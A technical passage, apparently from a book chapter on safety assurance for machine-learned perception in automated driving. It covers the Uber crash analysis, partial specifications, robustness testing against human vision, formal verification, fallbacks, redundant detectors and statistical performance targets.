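| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
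| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was concerned about false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The sensors had detected the woman more than five seconds before the impact, and her successive positions traced a path across the road. According to the NTSB, the software never predicted this path correctly because it did not classify her as a pedestrian, discarded her earlier positions when its classification of her changed, and could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

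The last of these is the clearest example of a false constraint from context, but correcting it alone would probably not have been enough, because a crossing goal for pedestrians would not have applied to an object the software classed as a bicycle. Discarding the object's earlier positions also violated an invariant the designers could have written down, namely that changing an object's label does not change where it has been.

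The crash also shows why a team should decide carefully which outputs affect safety. Salay and Czarnecki allow less rigorous development of a detector's class labels if only its bounding boxes are critical to safety. In Uber's car, the label helped determine the predicted path, so a wrong label could cause a collision even when the position was right.

The designers' assumption did not match how people behave, though it may have matched the law, since crossing at that spot was illegal in Arizona. Uber had evidence of this behavior before the crash. It had trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, they had reported encountering them, and the test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

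After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal. When Uber simulated the crash with the newer software, the car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path and braked in time. Because classification had also improved, the simulation does not show how much the new path rules contributed.

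The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors.

### A procedure for writing and challenging constraints

Uber's operators could have refuted the crosswalk assumption if somebody had written it down and asked them. A team should therefore treat each constraint as a claim about the world and ask people to look for exceptions. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar approach. Foundation models propose requirements, and then consistency checks, evidence and human review establish whether they are valid. A team could proceed as follows for the pedestrian detector.

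1. List candidate constraints of every type, and note whether each would reveal missed pedestrians or false alarms. Include at least one sufficient condition, because a detector that never finds anybody could otherwise comply.
2. Restate each constraint in terms that the system can measure. Say how it will identify a leg or estimate a height, and allow for the error.
3. Look for exceptions. Ask test drivers and wheelchair users, search recorded drives, and consult lists of attributes such as the one that Barzamini and colleagues compiled. Apply each invariant repeatedly, and check whether any two constraints leave an image with no permitted answer.
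4. Rank the remaining constraints, first by how certain they are and then by how many images they settle. Geometric facts, such as the effect of mirroring on a box, come first. Limits on body size with a generous margin come next, and habits such as using crosswalks come last. A habit should never be a reason to ignore a person, though it can help the car predict where to expect one.
5. Record the reason for each constraint, its known exceptions and the conditions under which it applies. Review it when the car moves to a new area or somebody reports another exception.

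The constraints left after this procedure mainly determine the answer for easy images. The sufficient condition covers a person standing in full view, and the height limit excludes objects such as lorries and giant billboard figures. Neither determines how the detector should treat anything shorter than the limit that does not show a complete standing body. That group includes dogs and dustbins, but also a crouching child, a wheelchair user and a man half hidden by a parked van. Invariants can require the detector to give the same answer when the light changes or the van is a different colour, but whether it recognises the man at all still depends on its training.

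## Using partial specifications in data collection, training, testing and operation

Salay and Czarnecki name five stages at which a written constraint can help: assembling the data, choosing the type of network, training it, checking the result, and monitoring the network's output on the road. A constraint that does little at one stage may be useful at another. For example, the rule that pedestrians are less than 8 feet tall hardly improves a training set, but a car can rely on it when its network's output is uncertain.

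### Finding and adding missing images

Barzamini and colleagues began by compiling their list of 135 words from Google's digitised books. A program then used the words' parts of speech to turn them into 57 statements, such as "pedestrian has-a wheelchair" and "pedestrian does jaywalking". The conversion was crude, and one result was "pedestrian has-a motorist".

The team combined five public image datasets to get a second set of statements. They ran an object detector over 52,010 images and used another network to infer how the objects were related, as in "woman wearing shorts". Comparing the datasets showed that EuroCity Persons illustrated 231 statements that none of the other four did, while CityPersons illustrated only nine such statements.

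They therefore chose to improve CityPersons. In the other four datasets, they found 2,797 images that showed something CityPersons lacked, and divided them among its training, validation and test sets. To test whether the selection mattered, they also trained a detector with the same number of extra images picked at random. The table gives the test results for that detector, YOLOv3. The scores are average precision, which in the second column also depends on how tightly the boxes fit.

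| Training images | Loose fit (50% overlap) | Average over stricter fits |
|---|---|---|
| CityPersons only | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| With random extra images | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| With selected extra images | 0.60 | 0.27 |

On the stricter measure, random images raised the score by 0.10 and selected images by 0.12. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding images from elsewhere, and the statements about pedestrians contributed about 0.02. Even that small difference is uncertain, because Barzamini and colleagues give one score per condition, with no spread between training runs, and because the selected images also supplied part of the test set, which favours a detector trained on images selected in the same way. They also tested a second detector, Faster R-CNN, whose score rose from 0.30 to 0.39, but they did not compare selected images with random ones for it.

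An overall average is also a poor measure of whether the method achieves its purpose. If a team adds wheelchair users to a dataset that had none, it needs to know how many wheelchair users the detector now finds. A few dozen wheelchair users in a large test set would barely change the average, even if the detector went from missing them all to finding them all.

Developers can also use constraints to generate images. If snow should not change the answer, a program can add snow to a labelled photograph and keep the label. Salay and Czarnecki call such images "known unknowns" because nobody has collected them but their labels follow from those of existing images. They suggest generating positive examples that meet a sufficient condition and negative examples that violate a necessary one. Altering existing images adds variety to a dataset, but, as Barzamini and colleagues point out, it cannot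 supply a feature that none of those images contains. If a dataset has no wheelchair users, developers still have to photograph or simulate them.

### Building constraints into training

The surest way to impose a constraint is to choose a network that cannot violate it. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, applies the same small filter at every position. If a person moves ten pixels to the right, the filter's response moves by the same amount, so the network does not have to learn separately what people look like in each part of the image. Researchers have designed similar networks for rotation. Salay and Czarnecki would require teams to prefer network types with such built-in properties, unless those types are less readable.

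The guarantee is weaker in practice because many networks keep only some positions from one layer to the next, so shifting the image by a single pixel can change the result. The guarantee also applies only to changes with a simple geometric description. Moving an image to the right is the same operation for every image, but snow falls differently in every scene, and no arrangement of filters cancels it out.

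For other constraints, developers can change the loss, the number that training reduces, which normally measures only the mismatch between the network's outputs and the labels. In 2017, Xu and colleagues proposed the *semantic loss*, an extra term that grows as the outputs make a violation of a rule more probable:

total loss = label loss + λ × (−log P)

Here P is the probability, according to the network's own outputs, that the rule holds, and λ sets how much the rule counts. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) works through the rule that at most one of two traffic lights, red and green, is on. Let r and g be the probabilities that a network assigns to each light being on. Three of the four combinations satisfy the rule, so

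P = r(1 − g) + (1 − r)g + (1 − r)(1 − g) = 1 − rg

If the network gives 0.9 for red and 0.8 for green, P is 0.28 and the extra term, using natural logarithms, is 1.27. Lowering green to 0.1 raises P to 0.91 and cuts the term to 0.09. The calculation needs no label, so developers can apply it to unannotated images.

A pedestrian detector could use the same formula for the rule that one person is not both a pedestrian and a rider. But a network that reports neither class has a P of 1 and receives no penalty, so training still needs the label loss to teach it to find people.

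Recent results suggest that a rule helps more when it determines more of the answer. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) trained networks with constraints that language models had translated into logic. Where the translation was correct, adding the semantic loss changed the average F1 score by no more than about 0.02. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both misses and false alarms. On sudoku, where the rules determine most of a puzzle's answer, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.15. The rules people can write about pedestrians don't determine the answer for most images.

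In driving, constraints may help more when labels are scarce. A survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), reports work by Stoian and colleagues, who replaced the "and" and "or" in logical rules with arithmetic so that the rules could be used in training. In one version, a statement joined by "and" gets the lower of its two parts' scores. With labels for 20% of the data, such rules improved average precision by up to 3.95%. The team also cut the memory needed from over 100 gibibytes to under 25, little enough for a modern graphics card.

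Adding a loss term for a rule does not guarantee that the network will satisfy the rule. Training trades the term off against the label loss, and a network that satisfies the rule on its training images may violate it on others. Some designs instead build the rule into the prediction step so that the network cannot output a forbidden combination. This guarantees only that the outputs are consistent with each other.

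### Testing against what people can see

An invariant for snow or blur needs a limit, because enough of either will hide a person in the image. Hu and colleagues set the limit by experiment, on the principle that a change that does not affect people's answers should not affect the network's either.

They needed one measure of change for blur, frost and brightness, because the same setting may ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one. Their measure, Δᵥ, uses an existing formula for how much of the original image's visual information remains. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and approaches 1 as the information disappears. They then defined two requirements for each kind of change.

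- **Correctness-preservation:** over all images with Δᵥ up to a threshold t_c, the network's accuracy must be at least as high as on the original images.
- **Prediction-preservation:** over all images with Δᵥ up to a threshold t_p, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for the slightest changes.

The second requirement needs no labels, so a team can check it on unlabelled recordings from the road.

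To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people online. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. The team started with 50 transformations from two software libraries, compared them with a checklist of hazards in computer vision, and selected eight, including frost, blur and sensor noise. For each transformation, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image, 80,000 in all. The threshold is the point at which people's performance falls by a statistically significant amount. For accuracy, it was a Δᵥ of 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for changes in colour.

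The team then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence, but failing this test does not show that a classifier violates them. With sensor noise, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% on the original images to 99.08% on noisy images within the human range, a gap of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, the gap plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, and it was about 0.0145. With the same standard deviation, even a perfect score on the noisy images would have failed, because the gap would have been −0.0047 and the total still above zero.

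Other failures were much clearer. RLAT, a classifier for small, low-resolution images, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Testing the requirement to keep the same answer also revealed a problem that the accuracy results did not show. A related classifier ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images, both on a standard benchmark and in Hu's test, but last for consistency. It kept its answer for 93.7% of images, below the required 99.9%.

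*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of damage and 16 categories of object. No network matched human accuracy across the whole range from intact to unrecognisable, and the gap was widest for blur. Some networks did better than people when noise had destroyed nearly all the visual information. A team can also train a network towards the human standard. After further training on a sample of about 12,000 images, a standard ResNet-50's average accuracy over the full range of one type of blur rose from 47% to 65%.

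Both studies tested classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, and neither asked people to find pedestrians. Detectors also have this weakness. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four recent detectors, three of them from the YOLO family, and all four became steadily less accurate as the damage to the images increased.

Human vision is an attractive standard because people already drive, but it has several limits:

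- A fifth of a second is less than a driver usually has. People given longer would probably tolerate more damage, so the thresholds may be too lenient.
- The thresholds belong to one collection of images. For frost, the threshold for accuracy was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on the small, low-resolution ones. A manufacturer would need a new experiment for its own camera and roads.
- Δᵥ works for changes such as noise, blur and lighting. It does not measure a change of viewpoint, a different posture or a van in front of somebody's legs.
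- People also miss pedestrians, especially at night. A requirement based on what they can see asks nothing of a detector in conditions where they fail, even if a thermal camera could do better.

The requirements are also relative to the network's own performance on undamaged images. A detector that misses half of all pedestrians on a clear day and half in frost satisfies correctness-preservation, so the specification still needs a minimum detection rate.

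### What a proof can cover

Tests sample the permitted changes, while formal verification tries to cover all of them. A verification tool takes a network, a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. It then tries either to prove that every input satisfying the precondition produces an output satisfying the postcondition, or to find a counterexample.

The most successful tools track ranges instead of single values. Suppose one step of a network calculates 2x − y, where x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and y anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The result must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The tool calculates such ranges through every layer. If the lowest possible final score for "pedestrian" is still above the threshold, this proves that every input in the starting ranges scores above it. Ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the tool often has to split the problem into smaller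 cases and try again. The number of cases can grow very quickly.

An annual competition shows how large a network the tools attempt to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks, the most relevant of which involves a version of YOLO, the family of detectors that SMIRK uses. To make it manageable, its designers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one and reduced the images to 52 by 52 pixels. The tool has to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object after any permitted change to the pixels. The detector is the same size as the one in the previous year's competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

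Other tasks involve larger networks but simpler questions. VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million weights, takes full-size photographs, and some of its tasks allow only one pixel to change. The transformers, a newer type of network, have two or three layers and classify tiny images with about 60% accuracy. Some tasks use traffic-sign classifiers that have roughly one to two million weights and take images up to 64 pixels wide.

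Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. The competition report lists classifiers for 32-by-32-pixel images that were trained to be provably robust. When each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change by at most 2, the best classified 84% of test images correctly but only 66% provably so. For changes of up to 8, a network of the same design reached 57% and 35%.

*LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal methods do not yet apply to large detection models and datasets. One alternative is to run the detector on many noisy copies of an image and take the median of its outputs, which gives a guarantee about small changes to the pixels. *LipSSD* describes this as difficult to deploy where a quick response is critical, as in emergency braking.

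The main limitation is that each proof covers only small pixel changes to one labelled image, and larger computers would not remove it. For a 52-by-52 colour image, letting every value change by up to 2 permits as many as 5⁸¹¹² different images, a number with more than 5,600 digits, but they all look like the same photograph. If the person in it lifts an arm or takes one step, many pixels change by far more than 2, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also does not cover people who are not in the dataset. If the detector misses the person in the original image, a tool could even prove that it misses them in all the variants.

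In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) moved closer to real conditions by verifying networks against small camera movements. They derived a formula for how each pixel changes when a camera turns or shifts in front of a flat surface, such as a road sign, and used it to test networks from earlier competitions. For traffic-sign classifiers, they could not certify any image against turns of up to five degrees or shifts of up to one metre, though 178 checks ran out of time. They also tested a classifier that tells pilots whether a runway is visible, which its developers had not trained for robustness. Only 16% of its images passed for shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% for turns of one degree.

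The geometry for a camera turning on the spot works for objects of any shape, including pedestrians, while the formula for shifts works only for flat objects. A team could in principle use the turning geometry to verify that a small pedestrian detector tolerates a slightly misaligned camera. This property is more useful than tolerance of invisible noise, because engineers can state in degrees how far a camera may be out of line.

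A proof about a neural network is more informative when its precondition covers a meaningful set of real situations. The networks for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision avoidance system, have 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. A precondition on these inputs can cover every encounter within a range of distances, angles and speeds. An equivalent precondition for a car's vision network would cover every image in which a person stands within 50 metres, but nobody can express that in terms of pixels.

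### Checks and fallbacks on the road

Since neither tests nor proofs can rule out errors, Salay and Czarnecki describe ways to surround a network with ordinary software. They present these as design patterns but don't measure how many errors each one prevents.

The simplest use of a partial specification is a *plausibility check*, in which a program compares each input with the precondition and each output with the postcondition. If the camera image is completely white, the input is outside the conditions the specification covers, and the car should not rely on the output. If a box corresponds to a person 12 feet tall, either the detection or the distance estimate is wrong. The program can then switch the function off and bring the car to a safe state. Because the program is conventional software, engineers can develop it to a high integrity level under ISO 26262. For SMIRK, switching off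 would leave braking to the driver, but a driverless car would need another way to stop safely.

Some rules are too hard to program even as checks. *LSRE* (2025) uses a vision-language model as the teacher to train a monitor that recognises violations of rules such as stopping for a school bus. Such a monitor may catch errors that a height check cannot, but its developers have to justify another learned component.

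In a *gated design*, the programmed rules run first. If they settle the answer, that answer is final. Only the remaining images go to the network, and developers could train it on those images alone. A plausibility check can raise an alarm and leave the decision to another part of the system, but a rule in the gate makes the decision itself. If a rule has an exception, the system will make an error every time that exception occurs, so only rules with no known exceptions belong in the gate. Salay and Czarnecki assume that the specification is reliable wherever it applies, but their own example rules hold only with high likelihood.

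Their *conservative fallback* adapts control engineering's simplex architecture, in which a simple, trustworthy controller takes over when a sophisticated one has trouble. The network classifies objects as usual, but when its confidence is low, the car treats any object less than 8 feet tall as a person, allowing for unpredictable movement and leaving more room. Applying this rule to every object would make driving impractical, since most things beside a road are less than 8 feet tall.

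In an invented example, other sensors detect 1,000 objects near the road, 100 of which are people, and the network fails to recognise seven of the people. It reports low confidence for five of those seven and also for 60 things that are not people, 50 of them under 8 feet. The fallback reduces the missed people from seven to two, but the car treats up to 50 more objects with unnecessary caution. The network confidently classified the remaining two people as something else. The design therefore depends on confidence scores that fall when the network is likely to be wrong, and on another sensor to find objects for which the camera's network draws no box at all. It is also better suited to a car that can slow down or move over than to a system like SMIRK, which can only brake or do nothing.

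A *safety envelope* relies least on the network. Engineers write a conventional program for a strengthened requirement, such as avoiding all obstacles instead of only pedestrians, and this program alone is responsible for safety. The network runs alongside it and can make the ride smoother or more efficient within the program's limits. This could work for a slow delivery van in a depot, where stopping for a cardboard box is acceptable. In SMIRK, the same design would cause ghost braking.

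### Why two detectors are not twice as safe

The last pattern is to combine the outputs of several different detectors. If a car brakes when either of two detectors detects a pedestrian, it fails to brake only when both miss the same person. If each detector missed 7% of pedestrians, which is SMIRK's limit within 50 metres, and their errors were independent, both would miss 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.49% of pedestrians, a 14-fold improvement.

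Errors are rarely independent, because a person in dark clothes at dusk is hard for any camera-based detector. Let p be the miss rate of each detector and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The share of people whom both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 14 times |
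| 0.1 | 1.1% | 6.1 times |
| 0.3 | 2.4% | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 1.9 times |
| 0.8 | 5.7% | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 7.0% | None |

A correlation of only 0.1 more than doubles the number of people whom both detectors miss.

Two detectors' errors can be correlated even if neither detector influences the other. Suppose 90% of pedestrians are easy to see and each detector misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard to see and each detector misses 52% of them. Each detector's overall miss rate is again 7%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, both detectors miss 2.7% of all pedestrians, more than five times the 0.49% expected if the errors were fully independent. Nearly all the pedestrians that both detectors miss are in the hard-to-see group.

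In the ResNet-50 experiment by D'Amour and colleagues, the errors of two copies had a correlation of at least 0.56. Each copy misclassified 24.1% of ordinary photographs, and two copies disagreed on 16%. Two copies always disagree when exactly one is wrong, so exactly one was wrong on at most 16% of photographs. The two error rates add up to 48.2%, which counts each shared error twice, so both copies were wrong on at least (48.2 − 16) / 2 = 16.1% of photographs. Independent errors would give 5.8%, and the difference implies the correlation above. These classifiers had the same design and training data, which makes them a poor choice to combine, but varying only the model type may not be enough either. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, different types of detector vote after training on the same data, and if that data contains no wheelchair users, all of them may miss wheelchair users.

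Braking when either detector reports a person also combines their false alarms. If each raises a false alarm in 1% of scenes, independently of the other, the pair does so in almost 2%. Braking only when both report a person reduces false alarms but raises the miss rate to as much as 14%. SMIRK's radar and camera work this way. The camera's network runs only after the radar has found an object, and the car does not brake if either one fails.

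A majority vote among three detectors can reduce both kinds of error. If each detector misses 7% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, the majority misses 1.4%. But with the easy and hard groups above, it still misses 5.4%. Voting helps with pedestrians whom most detectors already find, but each detector misses 52% of the hard group, so a vote raises the miss rate there slightly, to 53%.

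A camera is better paired with a sensor that has different weaknesses. Radar does not depend on daylight or the colour of a pedestrian's coat, although it has weaknesses of its own. Engineers should measure how often both sensors miss the same people, separately for darkness, rain and partly hidden pedestrians, because an average over easy scenes will make the sensors' failures look more independent than they are.

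Disagreements are also useful after the drive. Salay and Czarnecki recommend saving images for which the network had low confidence, and they cite a proposal by Fridman and colleagues to run two autopilots in one car and record the situations in which they differ. Both methods can find difficult images for the next round of data collection with little effort. Neither will flag a person whom both systems confidently missed, so people also need to review some recordings in which nothing appeared to go wrong.

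## Setting statistical performance targets

Redundant sensors, fallbacks and written constraints reduce the number of people a car fails to notice, but not to zero. The team therefore has to set a performance target for how many errors it will accept, as SMIRK's developers did with their 7% limit on missed pedestrians. The target is useful in a safety case only if the team derives it from the hazard and tests the detector on enough data to show that it meets the target.

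### Removing faults and accepting error rates

As Salay and Czarnecki observed, ISO 26262 accepts rare random failures in hardware but no known errors in software, and a learned component usually has some. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) regard this conflict as the most serious obstacle to applying ISO 26262 to automated driving. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. One example is a requirement to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre along the road. Developers can keep improving the detector, but intensive testing will always find cases that violate the requirement.

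In aviation, too, engineers set numerical failure limits only for hardware, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process to find and correct errors.

A failure probability for software can seem odd, because a trained network always gives the same output for the same image. Pai attributes the randomness to the inputs. If image *x* turns up with probability Pr(*x*), the network's failure probability is

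Σ w(x) × Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible images and w(*x*) is 1 if the network's output for *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. The result depends on the images as much as on the network. A car that moves from a dry city to a rainy one can have a new failure probability without any change to its software.

Werling and colleagues keep both principles but apply them to different failures. Engineers must still prevent and remove programming errors with the methods that ISO 26262 prescribes for the integrity level. For performance limits, such as detecting a pedestrian too late, engineers measure the size and frequency of the errors and check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This division is sensible, but some failures fit both descriptions. A detector that misses every wheelchair user may still meet its overall error limit, but once testers discover this pattern, the team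 can correct it and should treat it as a fault.

### From missed stop signs to a rate per frame

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI in January 2025, gives a worked example of a target by applying the standard to a camera-based road sign detector. The vehicle's safety analysis sets a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car is likely to encounter in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign.

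Hawkins gives no figures for these steps, so this example uses invented ones. If the car may miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles and passes 200 in that distance, it may miss 0.5% of them. The car also has many chances to detect each sign. At 30 mph it covers 80 metres in about six seconds, and a camera that takes 10 images, or frames, per second records about 60 frames of the sign. The system's designers decide how many of those frames must contain a detection before the car responds. They derive the distance, here 80 metres, from the car's highest speed and its worst braking performance, so that it can stop without braking hard.

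From this analysis Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

- **Missed signs:** the component must detect stop signs on the car's path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **False detections:** where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **Position:** the component must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

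The wording on false detections is ambiguous. It probably means that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one. But it could also forbid only false detections made with more than 99% confidence, which would allow any number at 98%. Under the first reading, false detections may occur in up to 1% of these frames. At 10 frames per second, that is one every 10 seconds on average, or 360 an hour. A car that braked for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it, so the requirement makes sense only if the car waits for several detections before it acts.

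### Errors in successive frames

Whether 95% is enough depends on how the errors are spread across frames. Suppose a car fails to stop if the detector misses the sign in five particular frames in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of this is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. If they are fully dependent, so that the detector misses either all five frames or none, it is 0.05, or one in 20. The first result is well within the invented budget of 0.5% and the second is 10 times over it, although the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames in both cases.

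Real errors fall between these extremes. Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, but a branch may hide a sign for several seconds. False detections vary in the same way. If the car brakes only after five detections in a row and the errors are independent, a 1% rate per frame causes one needless stop in about 30 years of continuous driving. If the false detections come in blocks of five, perhaps because an advertising board looks like a stop sign, the same rate causes one every 50 seconds.

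Pai works through a similar problem with published figures for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss 4 signs per 10,000 flights. Because an aircraft encounters two signs per flight on average, Pai halves the limit to 2 misses per 10,000 signs. The system looks at 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. The table shows the highest miss rate per image that would satisfy the limit if errors were independent.

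| Detections required in 12 images | Permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 12 | 0.0017% |

Requiring only one detection makes the target easy to meet, but it also lets a single false detection trigger a warning. If errors are fully dependent, the number of images makes no difference, and the detector's miss rate can be no higher than 0.02%. A per-frame target therefore also needs a per-sign target, such as a limit on the share of signs that the system fails to confirm in time.

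### What average precision measures

Hawkins next turns the three safety requirements into one for the network's developers. The network must detect stop signs with a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is the usual score for object detectors, and *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) explains how to calculate it.

A program first matches the detector's boxes with the boxes that annotators drew. It measures fit by *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This value is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. A detection normally counts as correct if the value is at least 0.5 and the program has not already matched an earlier detection to the same object, as *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) explains. *Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, and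 *recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Precision and recall both depend on how confident the detector must be before its output counts. Lowering this threshold usually finds more objects but also adds false detections. *Average precision* is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. Suppose a test set has four stop signs, and the detector's four boxes, in descending order of confidence, are correct, correct, wrong and correct. Precision at the three correct detections is 1, 1 and 0.75. A simple version of the calculation adds these values and divides by the number of signs, which gives 2.75 / 4 = 0.69. Mean average precision is the average of this score over all object classes.

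Hawkins describes the score as a weighted combination of the three safety requirements and says that developers must justify the choice of 0.90. Justifying it would be hard, because a detector can score 0.90 while violating any of the three requirements.

A detector that finds 90 of 100 signs and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.90, but it misses 10% of signs, twice the permitted 5%. Raising the pass mark to 0.95 would require the detector to find at least 95% of signs at its lowest confidence threshold, but the car may use a higher threshold, at which the detector could miss more signs.

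**False detections.** *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) shows that once a detector has found every object it will find, further false detections do not lower the score. In its tests, adding more and more duplicates of a correct box, all with 100% confidence, left the score unchanged. Precision depends on how many images without a stop sign the test set contains. An hour's drive might produce 36,000 frames, 600 of which show a stop sign. A detector that just meets the requirements on missed signs and false detections would make 570 correct detections and 354 false ones, a precision of 62%. On a test set of 1,000 images that all show a stop sign, with a false box in 1% of them, its precision would be 99%.

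A box centred on the sign with only 71% of its width and height covers half its area, so it just passes an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place a sign that is 60 metres away at 85 metres. At 60 metres, an error of 1.2 metres corresponds to a box about 2% too small, so keeping the error within that limit requires an intersection over union of about 0.96. Hawkins asks developers to show that a box with too little overlap also violates the limit in metres, but the safety argument needs the converse, that every box violating the limit in metres has too little overlap to pass.

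Averaging over classes can hide even more. With 43 classes of sign, a detector that scores 0.92 on 42 of them and 0.10 on stop signs has a mean of 0.90. Hawkins avoids this by applying the requirement to stop signs, but his wording does not specify the overlap threshold. Some teams average the score over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which more than halved the score of one pedestrian detector that Barzamini and colleagues tested.

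Oksuz and colleagues show three sets of detections for one image that have the same average precision but different faults. They propose a score that measures missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, both separately and together. For a safety requirement, the simplest solution is to test each limit directly at the confidence threshold the car will use. Average precision is still useful for comparing candidate networks during development.

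### How much data a target needs

A test on a limited number of images can only estimate an error rate. Suppose a detector makes no errors in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate were *p*, the probability of such a result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. When this is below 5%, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than *p*. Solving for *n* gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is about 3/p for small rates. Engineers call this the rule of three.

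| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single error raises the number of trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

Hawkins's dataset has about 52,000 images and 43 classes of traffic sign, and he sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing. If the classes were equally common, that would leave about 240 test images of stop signs. A detector that finds the sign in 228 of them has a measured rate of 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%, it could miss at most six signs, a measured rate of 97.5%. The example also requires the score to hold in different weather and light, so there are far fewer test images for each condition.

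The other 42 classes supply about 10,000 test images for measuring false detections. This is enough to test a limit of 1%, but the images are all of traffic signs. Hawkins names trees and advertising boards as things a detector might mistake for a stop sign, so the test needs many images of those too.

The calculations also assume independent trials, but successive frames of the same sign are not independent. Sixty frames from one approach contain much less information than one frame from each of 60 approaches, so a team that counts each frame as a trial will overstate its confidence.

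### Targets for a pedestrian crossing

Gauerhof and colleagues set comparable targets for a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing in daylight in the UK. The vehicle's safety requirement is to stop if a pedestrian is crossing. They derive three requirements for the detector from this and give a reason for each.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing when the car is 50 metres away | The car needs this distance to stop comfortably from 60 km/h on a damp road |
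| Miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five | The next component ignores changes that last only one frame |
| Place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position | This leaves a sufficient safety margin |

The distance leaves more room than they suggest. They assume that the car loses 20 km/h every second, so it stops in three seconds. At a steady rate this takes 25 metres, whereas the car would travel 50 metres in three seconds without braking. The extra 25 metres give the car 1.5 seconds to recognise the pedestrian before it has to brake.

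Gauerhof and colleagues allow a pedestrian detector to miss one frame in five, a higher rate than Hawkins's one in 20 for stop signs, but their limit applies to each pedestrian separately, whereas Hawkins's applies to all frames together. A detector that always finds 95% of stop signs and never finds the other 5% meets Hawkins's requirement. A pedestrian detector that behaved the same way would violate Gauerhof and colleagues' limit, because it would miss some people in every frame. However, their limit permits two missed frames in a row out of ten, and their justification covers only single missed frames.

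They trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of street videos, but could not test the limit of one frame in five because they had no system for following each person from frame to frame. Instead, they reported the averaged miss rate that is usual in pedestrian detection, which was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. This figure is not enough to determine whether the detector meets the requirement, because it does not distinguish misses scattered over many people from misses concentrated on a few.

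### Deriving targets from injury risk

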